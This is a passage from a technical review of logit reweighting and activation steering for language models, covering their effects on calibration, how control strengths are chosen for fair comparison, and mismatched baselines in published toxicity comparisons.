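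"Confidence" can refer to a token's probability, an answer's probability or a statement in words. *Calibration of Encoder Decoder Models for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) applies ECE to individual next-token predictions. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023) uses the probabilities of answers such as "Yes" and "No". A model can also write that it is 90% sure.

A control can change one kind of confidence without changing another. In the earlier MMLU example, a bias on "The" cut the token probability of C from 60% to 12%. But C held two thirds of the total probability of the four letters both before and after, so its probability as an answer didn't change. A word table that promotes "certainly" over "probably" could make the model's writing sound surer without changing either probability.

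### A push towards one answer

Suppose a calibrated model answers three equally common kinds of yes-or-no questions. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 on the first kind, 0.5 on the second and 0.8 on the third, and "yes" is correct at those same rates. A control then adds 1.5 to the logit of "yes". The table compares the effect of this control with that of changing the sampling temperature.

| | No control | Bias of 1.5 on "yes" | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
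|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" is right 20% of the time | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| "yes" is right 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "yes" is right 80% of the time | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| average calibration gap | 0 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| accuracy | 70% | 50% | 70% | 70% |

The bias moves every probability towards "yes". Temperature moves each one away from 0.5 when it is low and towards 0.5 when it is high. It never changes which answer is more probable, so accuracy with greedy decoding stays the same. In *The Calibration Channel Determines the Bayes-Error Proxy* (2026), the error rate on several two-answer tasks stayed constant as the temperature varied from 0.25 to 5, while ECE was lowest near 1.25.

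Researchers often repair an overconfident model by fitting a temperature on questions with known answers. In *PACT* (2026), a temperature that varied with the question lowered average ECE from 10.8% to 7.9% without changing any answers. Platt scaling also fits a shift $b$. *proxymate* (2026) writes it as $\sigma(as+b)$, where $s$ is a score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $s$ is the log-odds of "yes", a shift of −1.5 exactly reverses the bias in the table, which a temperature can't do.

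A logit bias can also worsen calibration without changing accuracy. Adding 1.5 to the "yes" logit changes the answer only if the probability of "yes" was between 0.18 and 0.50. Suppose a calibrated model gives "yes" a probability of 0.1 on half of the questions and 0.8 on the other half. The bias raises these probabilities to 0.33 and 0.95, so the model still answers "no" to the first group and "yes" to the second, and accuracy stays at 85%. The model now has 67% confidence in its "no" answers, which are right 90% of the time, and 95% confidence in its "yes" answers, which are right 80% of the time. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.19. Average confidence is 81%, only 4 points below accuracy, so comparing the two averages would miss most of the miscalibration.

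With logit reweighting, an application could take the answer from the modified logits and the confidence from the unmodified ones. If "yes" had a 20% probability before the bias made it the answer, the application would correctly report 20%. With steering, getting the unmodified logits requires running the model a second time with the vector off. In both cases, any confidence that the model states in words remains uncorrected.

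### When steering shifts the odds

Steering can have the same effect as a bias on an answer. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* models the log-odds of a concept $c$ as

$$\log\frac{p(c\mid x)}{1-p(c\mid x)} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha},$$

where $m$ is the steering strength, $N$ is the number of examples of the behaviour in the prompt $x$, and the other four symbols are fitted constants. Steering adds $am$ to the log-odds whatever the prompt. When $am$ is 1.5, it moves the concept's probability exactly as the bias moved "yes" in the table.

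In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered questions about whether it would say statements typical of a persona, such as a narcissist. Prompts contained up to 128 examples of the persona's answers. Across five personas, the predicted probabilities correlated with the model's own at an average of 0.98 for steering strengths left out of the fitting.

The persona's answer was "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the other half, so steering had to favour different answers on different statements, which a fixed bias on one word can't do. On factual questions, steering towards optimism might likewise raise "yes" for "Will the bridge open on time?" and "no" for "Will the bridge open late?" A test that measured only a general preference for "yes" would miss this distortion. If the formula holds, questions on which optimism favours neither answer should keep their calibration.

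The derivation assumes that concept directions are nearly orthogonal, as mentioned earlier, and that each answer directly reveals the concept. It covers only a concept and its opposite, at moderate steering strengths. The predicted curve held for strengths between −3 and 3 for three of the personas, but only between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two based on moral nihilism. On some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, steering had no clear effect.

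The high correlation also doesn't show that every question shifts by the same amount, because the constants were fitted to averages over many prompts. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that steering effects vary widely between behaviours and can be counterproductive. If steering added 3 to the log-odds on half of the questions and nothing on the rest, the average shift would be 1.5, but subtracting 1.5 from all of them would leave every answer miscalibrated.

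### When a changed probability is the goal

The persona experiments didn't measure calibration. They couldn't have with their questions, which were about whether the model would say something and so had no correct answers. If steering towards a persona raises the probability of agreement from 10% to 90%, that is the intended effect.

Even on factual questions, shifting a model's log-odds can improve its calibration. Suppose a model was trained on data from a hospital where one patient in five had an infection, and is now used in a clinic where half do. If the patients are otherwise similar, its predicted odds of infection should quadruple by Bayes' rule, so adding 1.39 to the log-odds improves calibration. The same shift would worsen calibration at the original hospital.

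As with KL divergence, collateral damage to calibration shows most clearly on questions unrelated to the target, but the questions must have known answers. A control for optimism shouldn't change how sure the model is that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The test should also include questions where the model is unsure, because a bias of 1.5 raises a probability of 0.5 by 32 points but raises a probability of 0.99 by less than 1.

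A large steering vector could lower ECE on unrelated questions without adding any knowledge. The normalisation described earlier can make the vector act partly like a higher temperature, which would lower ECE in an overconfident model.

### Measurements under steering

The clearest measurements come from steering that targets confidence itself. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), Miao and Ungar asked models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, and had them answer it in a separate run. They steered only the run in which the model stated its confidence, so its accuracy couldn't change. On MMLU, the average confidence of Llama-3.1-8B was 48.5% without steering, 18.9% at a strength of −0.75 and 88.3% at 0.75. The two steered averages are 69.4 points apart, so at least one of them must differ from the model's accuracy by 34.7 points or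 more.

When the model answered and rated its confidence in the same run, stronger steering also reduced accuracy. Separating the two steps avoids this damage to the answers, but the main results then don't measure the effect of steering when it changes both the answers and the confidence ratings.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) used a similar separation to make two 3-billion-parameter models less overconfident. Each model answered a factual question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. During the rating, the researchers steered ten attention heads and feed-forward layers that raised confidence in wrong answers. These are the results on PopQA, a set of about 14,000 factual questions.

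| Steering strength | Qwen2.5-3B, ECE | Qwen2.5-3B, Brier | Llama-3.2-3B, ECE | Llama-3.2-3B, Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.492 | 0.430 | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.245 | 0.193 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.5 | 0.111 | 0.130 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.145 | 0.146 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

On Llama, going from 0.5 to 0.6 improved the ECE but worsened the Brier score. The average confidence moved closer to the accuracy, but the ratings probably became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Choosing between the two settings by ECE alone would have meant using 0.6, even though its confidence ratings were probably less informative.

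Zhao and colleagues also tried correcting the model's stated confidence afterwards. On Llama and PopQA, a fitted temperature reduced ECE only from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008, probably because the model was wrong far more often than right. No temperature can bring a confidence of 90% below 50%, which leaves a gap of at least 30 points if the answers are right 20% of the time. Platt scaling can go below 50% because it also adds a shift. On MMLU, where Llama's ECE started at only 0.176, temperature worked about as well as Platt scaling.

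Evidence on calibration as a side effect is much weaker. In *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026), Miao, Cho and Ungar report the accuracy and ECE of three 7-billion-parameter models under inference-time intervention (ITI). *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced this method, which steers a subset of attention heads to make answers more truthful. The baseline is the unsteered model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

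| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy, baseline → ITI | ECE, baseline → ITI | ECE ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Mistral | 61.9% → 61.9% | 8.58% → 26.01% | 3.03 |
| ARC-Challenge | Qwen2.5 | 64.3% → 63.9% | 4.84% → 14.67% | 3.03 |
| ARC-Challenge | DeepSeek | 54.2% → 52.7% | 6.20% → 18.80% | 3.03 |
| HellaSwag | Mistral | 81.2% → 74.4% | 32.88% → 12.18% | 0.37 |
| HellaSwag | Qwen2.5 | 77.6% → 71.1% | 28.51% → 10.56% | 0.37 |
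| HellaSwag | DeepSeek | 76.4% → 70.0% | 29.48% → 10.92% | 0.37 |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ECE tripled while accuracy hardly changed. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, accuracy fell but ECE improved. Taken at face value, these results are good evidence that measuring accuracy isn't a substitute for measuring calibration.

The last column is a reason for doubt, however, because three different models are very unlikely to respond to steering with the same ratio to two decimal places. Another entry looks wrong. On the maths benchmark Math-MC, Mistral with ITI has an accuracy of 27.55% and an ECE of 75.94%. If the model had been 100% confident in every answer, its ECE would have been 72.45%, and it could exceed that only by being less confident in right answers than in wrong ones. The ITI figures may not come from three independent measurements,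 and they shouldn't be relied on much until someone repeats them.

### Measurements under logit reweighting

CORAL reads hidden states but doesn't change them. A small network uses them to predict the error in each answer's probability, and CORAL adds the prediction to that probability, so it is a form of logit reweighting. On MMLU, it lowered Mistral's ECE from 18.46% to 3.27% and raised accuracy from 61.3% to 64.2%. Because Miao and colleagues trained the network to correct these probabilities, the improvement is a target effect. Comparing it with ITI's ECE wouldn't show whether reweighting or steering does more collateral damage.

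Published calibration errors for contrastive decoding, DExperts and classifier-free guidance are hard to find, if any exist. By their formulas, classifier-free guidance and context-aware decoding at a strength of 1 double the log-odds between two answers that are equally likely without the prompt or passage. This is equivalent to a temperature of 0.5, so a well-calibrated 80% becomes 94%. DExperts shifts the odds between answers only where its expert and anti-expert give them different odds, so its effect on unrelated questions depends on how similar the two models are on those questions.

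In the earlier Paris and Lyon example, contrastive decoding lost an easy answer that both models knew. Chang, Peng and colleagues describe the same weakness in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (2024). This weakness also distorts confidence. Suppose the method scores two answers by the strong model's log-probability minus the weak model's. If both models give the right answer a probability of 90%, the method gives it 50%. If the strong model gives it 60% and the weak one 20%, the method gives it 86%, so confidence is higher on the harder question.

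In *Decoding Uncertainty*, Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025) tested how well a model's uncertainty ranks its outputs by quality, with a score of 100 for a perfect ranking. They measured uncertainty as the average entropy of the next-token distributions. With contrastive decoding on Llama 2 7B Chat, the score fell from 49 to 25 on trivia questions but rose from 25 to 62 on German-to-English translation.

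They also tested DoLa, which computes new token scores by contrasting the model's final layer with an earlier one. These are the results for trivia questions.

| Model | Average entropy, greedy → DoLa | Ranking score, greedy → DoLa |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 0.13 → 0.05 | 49.1 → 49.2 |
| Llama 3 8B RLHF | 0.80 → 0.41 | 20.3 → 18.4 |
| Zephyr 7B | 0.44 → 0.26 | 53.8 → 52.0 |

DoLa cut the entropy roughly in half, which makes the model look much surer of its words, but the ranking score hardly changed. That score depends only on the order of the uncertainties, and halving all of them leaves the order the same. Checking whether the extra confidence was justified requires ECE, which compares the model's confidence with the share of answers that were right at each confidence level.

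No study appears to have measured calibration error as a side effect of both logit reweighting and hidden-state steering on the same model and questions. Even broad evaluations of steering leave it out. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), for example, compares 23 methods on 15 measures, including truthfulness, social bias and refusal, but not calibration. Adding a calibration measure would often take little extra work, because a test program that picks the most probable letter on MMLU has already computed the probabilities needed to calculate ECE and the Brier score.

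## At what control strength should two methods be compared?

The same control can leave fluency, variety, knowledge and calibration intact at one strength and damage all of them at another. Any comparison of two methods therefore compares two operating points, the strengths at which researchers report results. It is usually fairest to compare the methods at strengths that produce the same target effect. Finding those strengths takes more work than running each method once at its default setting.

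### Settings without a common unit

A strength of 1.5 means something different in a word-table method such as SWAI, in DExperts and in hidden-state steering. In a word-table method, the strength is a bias $\delta$ in logits, which multiplies the odds of every favoured token against an unfavoured one by the same factor. In DExperts, the strength is a weight on the difference between two models' logits, so its effect depends on the size of that difference. A weight of 2 adds 0.4 to a token's logit if the expert's logit is 0.2 higher than the anti-expert's, and 6 if it is 3 higher. In steering, the strength is a multiplier $\alpha$ that scales a vector inside the network, and the later layers turn that vector into logit changes that vary with the context.

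Even two steering methods rarely use the same strength scale. On the smaller of two Gemma 2 models, Yang and colleagues tested strengths from 0.04 to 1 for a method that rotates the hidden state, and from 10 to 1,100 for one that follows the gradient of a learned function.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, converts the multiplier used in contrastive activation addition into a dose relative to the size of the hidden state:

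$$\eta = |\alpha|\,\frac{m}{r}$$

At a given layer, $m$ is the average length of the steering vectors and $r$ is the average length of the unsteered hidden states. With $m=4$ and $r=40$, a multiplier of 1.5 gives a dose of 0.15. At a layer where $r=100$, the same multiplier and $m$ give a dose of 0.06.

The dose makes steering settings easier to compare across layers and models, but a logit bias has no dose, and equal doses can have different effects. A dose of 0.5 at right angles to the hidden state turns it by 27 degrees, while the same dose along the hidden state only lengthens it.

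### A trade-off curve from invented data

The figures in this table are invented for the example of the publisher who wants science answers that a ten-year-old can read. With each method, the model answers the same 1,000 questions at every strength. The target effect is the share of answers that readers judge simple enough, and the damage is the number of extra wrong answers per 100 compared with the unsteered model.

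| Word table, $\delta$ | Simple answers | Extra errors | Steering, $\alpha$ | Simple answers | Extra errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 1 | 2 | 30% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2 | 4 | 48% | 4 |
| 1.5 | 62% | 5 | 6 | 65% | 6 |
| 2 | 66% | 11 | 8 | 78% | 10 |
| 3 | 58% | 24 | 10 | 84% | 19 |

When a paper compares the two methods at only one setting, the choice of setting can determine which looks better. The word table produces more simple answers and fewer errors than steering at $\delta=1$ and $\alpha=4$, but steering does better on both measures at $\delta=2$ and $\alpha=8$.

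A trade-off curve avoids this by showing all the settings. The horizontal axis shows the target effect and the vertical axis shows the damage, with one point for each strength and a line joining the points in order. To compare the methods at 60% simple answers, the publisher reads the height of each curve there. The word table reaches 60% five sixths of the way from $\delta=1$ to $\delta=1.5$, which gives $2+\frac{5}{6}\times 3=4.5$ extra errors. Steering reaches 60% between $\alpha=4$ and $\alpha=6$, with 5.4 extra errors.

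| Simple answers required | Extra errors, word table | Extra errors, steering |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 60% | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| 65% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 75% | not reached | 9.1 |

The curves cross at about 62%, so the better method depends on how much simplification the publisher needs. The gap at 60% is too small to show which method is better there. If one method is right and the other wrong on 10% of the 1,000 questions, the standard error of the gap is about 1 point. The gap of 3.5 points at 65% is much harder to attribute to chance.

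The publisher could achieve the results on the straight lines between points by mixing two strengths. For example, using $\delta=1.5$ on a random five sixths of the questions and $\delta=1$ on the rest would give 60% simple answers and 4.5 extra errors on average. This interpolation works for measures that average over answers, but not for perplexity or for variety across a set of answers. Using an intermediate strength is safer, and it may do better than the mixture.

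The word table has no result at 75% because its effect peaks at 66%. Extending its curve would mean making up a number. The publisher should record that the method didn't reach the target, along with its highest effect and the damage at that point. That is enough to choose steering here, because steering reaches 75% with fewer errors than the word table makes at its peak.

The last word-table setting gives 58% simple answers with 24 extra errors, while a weaker bias gives the same share with 4. When two strengths of one method have the same effect, a comparison at equal effect should use the one that does less damage.

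Another option is to allow both methods the same amount of damage and compare their effects. If the publisher accepts 5 extra errors per 100, the word table gives 62% simple answers and steering gives about 57%. With 10 extra errors, the figures are 65% and 78%. This comparison is always possible because a strength of zero does no damage.

### SWAI and a sweep without a damage measure

An and colleagues released SWAI in January 2026 and later revised it. The exact score in its word table is

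$$z(v)=\frac{\ell_{\text{target}}(v)-\ell_{\text{other}}(v)}{\sqrt{1/c_{\text{target}}(v)+1/c_{\text{other}}(v)}}$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's log-odds and $c$ is its count, both lightly smoothed and computed separately for the target texts and the other texts. The denominator is the estimated standard error. A word that occurs 300 times in 100,000 tokens of elementary text and 200 times in 200,000 tokens of other text scores about 12. If the counts were 3 and 2, the difference in log-odds would be the same but the score would be 1.2. In the real table for elementary text, "people" scores 13.7 and the full stop scores 12.9, so the control probably shortens sentences as well as words.

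At each step, SWAI takes the model's 100 most probable tokens and adds $\delta$ to the logits of the 50 with the highest scores. If those 50 hold half of the probability, a $\delta$ of 1.5 raises their share to 82%, but if they already hold 95%, it raises their share only to 99%. The same $\delta$ can therefore change the distribution a lot at one step and very little at the next.

An and colleagues varied the control strength $\delta$ on one task, in which the base version of Llama 3.1 8B rewrote news articles at an elementary, intermediate or advanced level. Accuracy is the share of rewritten articles that GPT-4o placed at the intended level. It was 64.67% at $\delta=1$, peaked at 84.53% at $\delta=1.5$ and fell at 2 and 2.5. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, followed the same pattern.

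They attribute the fall to lost fluency and coherence. However, the sweep reports only accuracy and F1, which belong on the horizontal axis of a trade-off curve, and not the damage that belongs on the vertical axis. A user therefore can't tell whether $\delta=1$ would have done much less damage.

Damage may also affect the accuracy figures. An and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose the lower level when text was too corrupted to judge reliably. Such text therefore tends to count as a failure when the target is advanced and as a success when it is elementary.

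They do report perplexity for the main comparison, at one setting per method. Each cell in the table gives accuracy and then perplexity.

| Task | Model | Prompting | GeDi | DExperts | SWAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| reading level | Llama 3.1 8B | 37.1%, 11.99 | 39.0%, 11.88 | 35.1%, 13.12 | 84.5%, 8.88 |
| reading level | Llama 3.2 1B | 28.9%, 13.49 | 37.7%, 13.46 | 15.6%, 14.44 | 71.1%, 12.48 |
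| politeness | Llama 3.1 8B | 56.7%, 18.58 | 22.1%, 51.97 | 68.8%, 15.62 | 77.2%, 25.92 |
| politeness | Llama 3.2 1B | 49.5%, 38.81 | 15.6%, 64.73 | 71.4%, 21.70 | 79.2%, 31.85 |

On reading level, SWAI has the highest accuracy and the lowest perplexity, so it leads on both measures without any need to match control strengths. On politeness, it is more accurate than DExperts but has much higher perplexity. A smaller $\delta$ might have matched the accuracy of DExperts with a lower perplexity, but one setting per method is not enough to tell.

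The perplexities are weak evidence about collateral damage for reasons beyond the measure's bias towards plain wording. An and colleagues don't say which model or text the perplexities come from, and they give no figure for the unsteered model. They list no control strengths for GeDi or DExperts, which may have run at poor settings. Prompting is a weak baseline here because the base models aren't trained to follow instructions. The main baselines include no hidden-state steering method.

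### A limit on the damage

Raj first sets a limit on acceptable damage and then looks for the largest effect within it. The study applied contrastive activation addition to four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and seven behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 cases.

For each model and behaviour, Raj chose the layer by its target effect alone and then tried multipliers from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. A multiplier passed if it lowered accuracy on MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by no more than a set limit, which was 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. To be cautious, Raj applied the limit to the lower end of a confidence interval for the change in accuracy, on whichever of the three benchmarks had the worst result. Raj then fixed the passing multiplier with the largest effect and tested it on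 new questions.

| Permitted loss | Cases with a passing multiplier above or below zero | Of these, passed again on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

To pass again, a setting had to keep its target effect and stay within the damage limit. At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their effect, but only 9 stayed within the limit. Choosing the highest permitted control strength is probably one reason the other 15 exceeded it, because this choice favours settings whose damage happened to look small on the first set of questions.

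The tests are also too imprecise for the strict limit. If steering corrects 3% of 1,500 answers and makes another 3% wrong, the true loss is zero, but the lower end of the confidence interval would still be at least 1 point below zero, so this harmless setting would fail. Raj acknowledges that low survival at 1 point may partly reflect conservative bounds instead of real damage.

Settings that met the 3-point limit still did damage on benchmarks that Raj had not used to select them. On average, perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 6.6% and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.2 points. The GSM8K test had only 64 questions, and the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases, but the average loss was more than three times the limit for the protected tests. Raj warns that passing those tests doesn't guarantee that other capabilities are preserved.

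The amount of steered text may again explain the difference, since Raj's steering starts where the answer begins and GSM8K solutions are much longer than MMLU answers.

A method's effect on the target behavior can also depend on the type of test. Raj chose strengths using questions with two possible answers, then had the models write freely. In the free writing, negative steering lowered the average sycophancy rating from 2.29 to 1.35 out of 4, and positive steering raised it to 2.77. But steering in either direction raised the hallucination rating from 1.86 to about 2.08. Two methods with equal effects on multiple-choice questions may therefore have very different effects on essays. Researchers should match strengths on the kind of output that users will receive.

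### One score for effect and damage

Some researchers avoid drawing a curve by combining effect and damage into one number and choosing the strength that maximises it. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, introduced a widely used score of this kind for comparing steering methods. A language model rates each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the target concept ($C$), relevance to the instruction ($I$) and fluency ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean of the three:

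$$O=\frac{3}{1/C+1/I+1/F}$$

If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0, so a method can't score well by repeating the concept's name in gibberish or by producing excellent prose that ignores the concept.

Different failures can get the same score, though. An awkward but otherwise perfect response gets 1.5, and so does a fluent but only loosely relevant one. Choosing the strength with the highest average score can also damage every answer. Suppose a weak setting makes half of the answers perfect and leaves the concept out of the rest, for an average of 1.0. A strong setting puts the concept in every answer but lowers relevance and fluency to 1, for an average of 1.2. The strong setting scores higher, even though a user might prefer to run the weak one twice and keep the better answer.

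Yang and colleagues used the score to choose one strength for each adjustable method on Gemma 2 9B. Their results, given as changes from the unsteered model on English prompts, show how much the score can leave out.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency | Gain in combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-PSR (steering) | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 |
| prompt written by another model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 |
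| fixed prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 |
| RePS (steering) | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.88 |
| FLAS (steering) | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

The two prompts have almost the same combined score, but one lowers relevance by 0.04 points and the other by 0.51. RePS and FLAS also have similar combined scores, although RePS lowers relevance much more and expresses the concept more strongly. Reporting the three ratings separately would let readers choose between the methods.

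### Twenty-three methods on the same axes

A-PSR, which adds trained vectors at every layer with a strength that varies by token, beats the best prompt on the combined score. Yang and colleagues released a test suite, SteerScope, to examine whether it still looks better after a wider check for damage. The suite covers 19 steering methods and four baselines, made up of two kinds of prompt and two kinds of fine-tuning. They ran all 23 on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, mostly on 500 concepts. They did not include any logit-reweighting methods.

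Of SteerScope's 15 metrics, one rates the target effect, 11 cover side effects, including changes in fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias and responses to harmful requests, and three concern transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. Yang and colleagues ran most steering methods at 14 strengths so they could plot trade-off curves, measuring damage as the average of the 11 side-effect metrics.

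On both Gemma models, every steering method that exceeded the effect of the prompt written by another model also had a larger average side effect. A-PSR had average losses of 0.11 and 0.12, where 1 is the full range of each measure. Steering could reach stronger effects than that prompt, which had only one setting and so can't serve a user who needs a stronger effect.

The average can hide a severe failure. If one of the 11 measures fell across its whole range and the others didn't change, the average loss would be only 0.09. Yang and colleagues therefore tried a million random sets of weights. When all weightings were equally likely, in more than 99.8% of draws on either model, no competing setting beat the prompt on both effect and side effects. That share fell to 89% on the smaller model and 92% on the larger when the weights were concentrated on a few measures. The conclusion is robust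 for users who care about many kinds of damage, but someone who cares about only one kind needs the curve for that measure.

The choice of layer may have put some steering methods at a disadvantage. All methods that steer a single layer used layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. Raj found the strongest effects between 35% and 52% of the way through three models and between 63% and 70% of the way through a fourth. Layer 20 may therefore be too late in the smaller Gemma model, although Raj did not test any Gemma models. An operating point includes the layer and the vector as well as the strength.

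The choice of vector can change a ranking too. *AxBench* found that simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) selected and labelled the autoencoder directions with a different, supervised procedure, and its results came close to those of LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, on the same benchmark. A carefully tuned method will tend to beat one run with a poor vector, even if researchers sweep the strength of both.

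### Choosing the strength on the test questions

If researchers sweep several strengths and report the best one's score on the same questions they used to pick it, that score tends to be too high, because luck helps decide which setting looks best. Suppose four settings all have a true accuracy of 80%, and a researcher tests each on a separate set of 300 questions. The best of the four will score about 82.4% on average. With 14 settings, the best will score about 84%. The bias is smaller when all settings are tested on the same questions, because their errors then partly overlap.

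An and colleagues' main result, 84.53%, is also the peak of their sweep, and they mention no separate texts for choosing $\delta$. The figure may therefore be a little high, but choosing the best of four settings can't explain a 45-point lead over GeDi. They also used $\delta=1.5$ for politeness, where they report no sweep, so that result is less exposed to this bias.

Yang and colleagues chose strengths on the full English evaluation set, which they acknowledge may be optimistic. Their trade-off curves show every strength, so the main conclusion doesn't depend on that choice. Any remaining luck should favour steering, which had many settings to choose from while prompting had one. Even so, prompting's position relative to steering did not change.

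Using separate questions for the final test removes the problem. In Raj's study, the average target effect was 0.125 on the questions used for selection and 0.124 on new ones, so luck hardly affected it. The damage figures were much less reliable, which retesting the effect alone would not have shown.

### Random directions and shuffled tables

Matching two methods on their target effect doesn't show whether either works for the reason its designers give. A large push in any direction might change the behaviour, so researchers also run controls that apply a push of the same size in a direction unrelated to the behaviour.

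An and colleagues shuffled their table so that each token received another token's score. Per-class accuracy fell by 28 to 46 points on reading level and by 25 to 36 points on politeness. Using the table for the wrong class lowered accuracy more, from 91.7% to 9.5% when the target was elementary text and SWAI used the advanced table. A bias on arbitrary tokens therefore doesn't explain the effect. This test covers only the target effect. Measuring perplexity with the shuffled table would help to show how much damage any bias of that size does.

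For steering, Raj used three kinds of control vector, with 20 of each per setting. The first kind was random directions with the same length as the real vector. The second was computed from the original example pairs after randomly swapping their "with" and "without" labels. The third was random directions scaled until they changed the next-token distribution as much as the real vector did on 48 unrelated prompts, measured by $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$. Matching the divergence is a stricter test than matching the length, because a random direction may have little effect on later layers.

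Across the four models, the real vectors raised the probability of the intended answer by 8 to 17 percentage points on average. The controls changed it by −1.1 to 1.4 points on average. The target effect therefore depends on the learned direction and not only on how much the push disturbs the output.

As a control, Yang and colleagues made a random vector by splitting the training examples at random and taking the difference between the two halves' means. On Gemma 2 9B, this vector lowered relevance by 0.02 and fluency by 0.03, while the ordinary difference-of-means vector lowered them by 0.38 and 0.14. Much of the damage may therefore come from the concept direction itself. But two random halves of a dataset have similar means, so the random vector may have been smaller and done less damage for that reason. Running the same damage tests on Raj's divergence-matched directions would separate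 the two explanations.

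## Why do published trade-offs for the two families not line up?

Matching steering and logit reweighting on their target effect only works if both sets of results come from the same experiment. Published comparisons often don't meet this condition, because researchers run their own method and copy the other family's figures from an earlier paper. The two experiments may use different sampling methods, scoring models and prompts, and these differences can change the figures by more than either method does.

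### One table, two experiments

Turner and colleagues tested whether activation addition makes OPT less toxic. They drew 1,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and scored the toxicity of the continuations from 0 to 1 with Google's Perspective API. They listed their results beside the figures Pei and colleagues had published for two versions of PREADD on the same model. PREADD-S pushes away from a handwritten prefix that describes toxic text. PREADD-D pushes away from a real toxic sentence, which it picks for each prompt from a bank of 1,000.

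| Method | Origin of the figures | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsteered OPT | own run | 0.134 | 8.9 |
| activation addition | own run | 0.112 | 13.8 |
| PREADD-S | copied | 0.134 | 51.7 |
| PREADD-D | copied | 0.122 | 56.6 |

The unsteered row is a baseline only for activation addition. Compared with that row, PREADD-S seems to leave toxicity unchanged and raise perplexity almost sixfold, while activation addition does better on both measures. But when Pei and colleagues ran unsteered OPT themselves, its toxicity was 0.152 and its perplexity was 49.9. Comparing each method with the baseline from its own experiment gives a different result.

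| Method | Toxicity, before → after | Change | Perplexity, before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| activation addition | 0.134 → 0.112 | −16% | 8.9 → 13.8 | +55% |
| PREADD-S | 0.152 → 0.134 | −12% | 49.9 → 51.7 | +4% |
| PREADD-D | 0.152 → 0.122 | −20% | 49.9 → 56.6 | +13% |

Dividing each method's perplexity by its baseline reverses the fluency ranking. PREADD-D now shows a larger cut in toxicity than activation addition and a much smaller rise in perplexity. Subtracting the baseline instead gives a third order, with perplexity rising by 1.8 points for PREADD-S, 4.9 for activation addition and 6.7 for PREADD-D.

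The film-review experiments described earlier have the same problem. Turner and colleagues describe fluency as 1.5 to 3 times worse under activation addition and 7 times worse under PREADD. They appear to have calculated the 7 by dividing PREADD's perplexity by their own baseline.

| Direction | Method | Success, before → after | Perplexity, before → after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive to negative | activation addition | 17.5% → 43.2% | 8.95 → 24.2 | 2.7 |
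| positive to negative | PREADD-S | 16.8% → 63.1% | 51.3 → 68.4 | 1.3 |
| negative to positive | activation addition | 44.5% → 56.4% | 9.38 → 20.95 | 2.2 |
| negative to positive | PREADD-S | 14.1% → 62.4% | 49.6 → 67.1 | 1.4 |

The target effects aren't comparable either. Unsteered OPT turned negative reviews positive 44.5% of the time in the activation addition experiment and 14.1% of the time in the PREADD experiment. Turner and colleagues noticed the difference and found that their higher figure held under several sampling settings, including those used for PREADD. The two teams judged sentiment with different classifiers, which may explain the gap. PREADD-S's 62.4% is a gain of 48 points and activation addition's 56.4% is a gain of 12, so the final percentages are a poor measure of each control's effect.

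### How sampling sets the baseline

Without any control applied, OPT scored 8.9 in one experiment and 49.9 in the other. The most likely cause is a difference in top-p, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens, added in order until their total probability reaches $p$. Turner and colleagues used a top-p of 0.3, while the PREADD runs used 1.0, which keeps the whole vocabulary (pure sampling).

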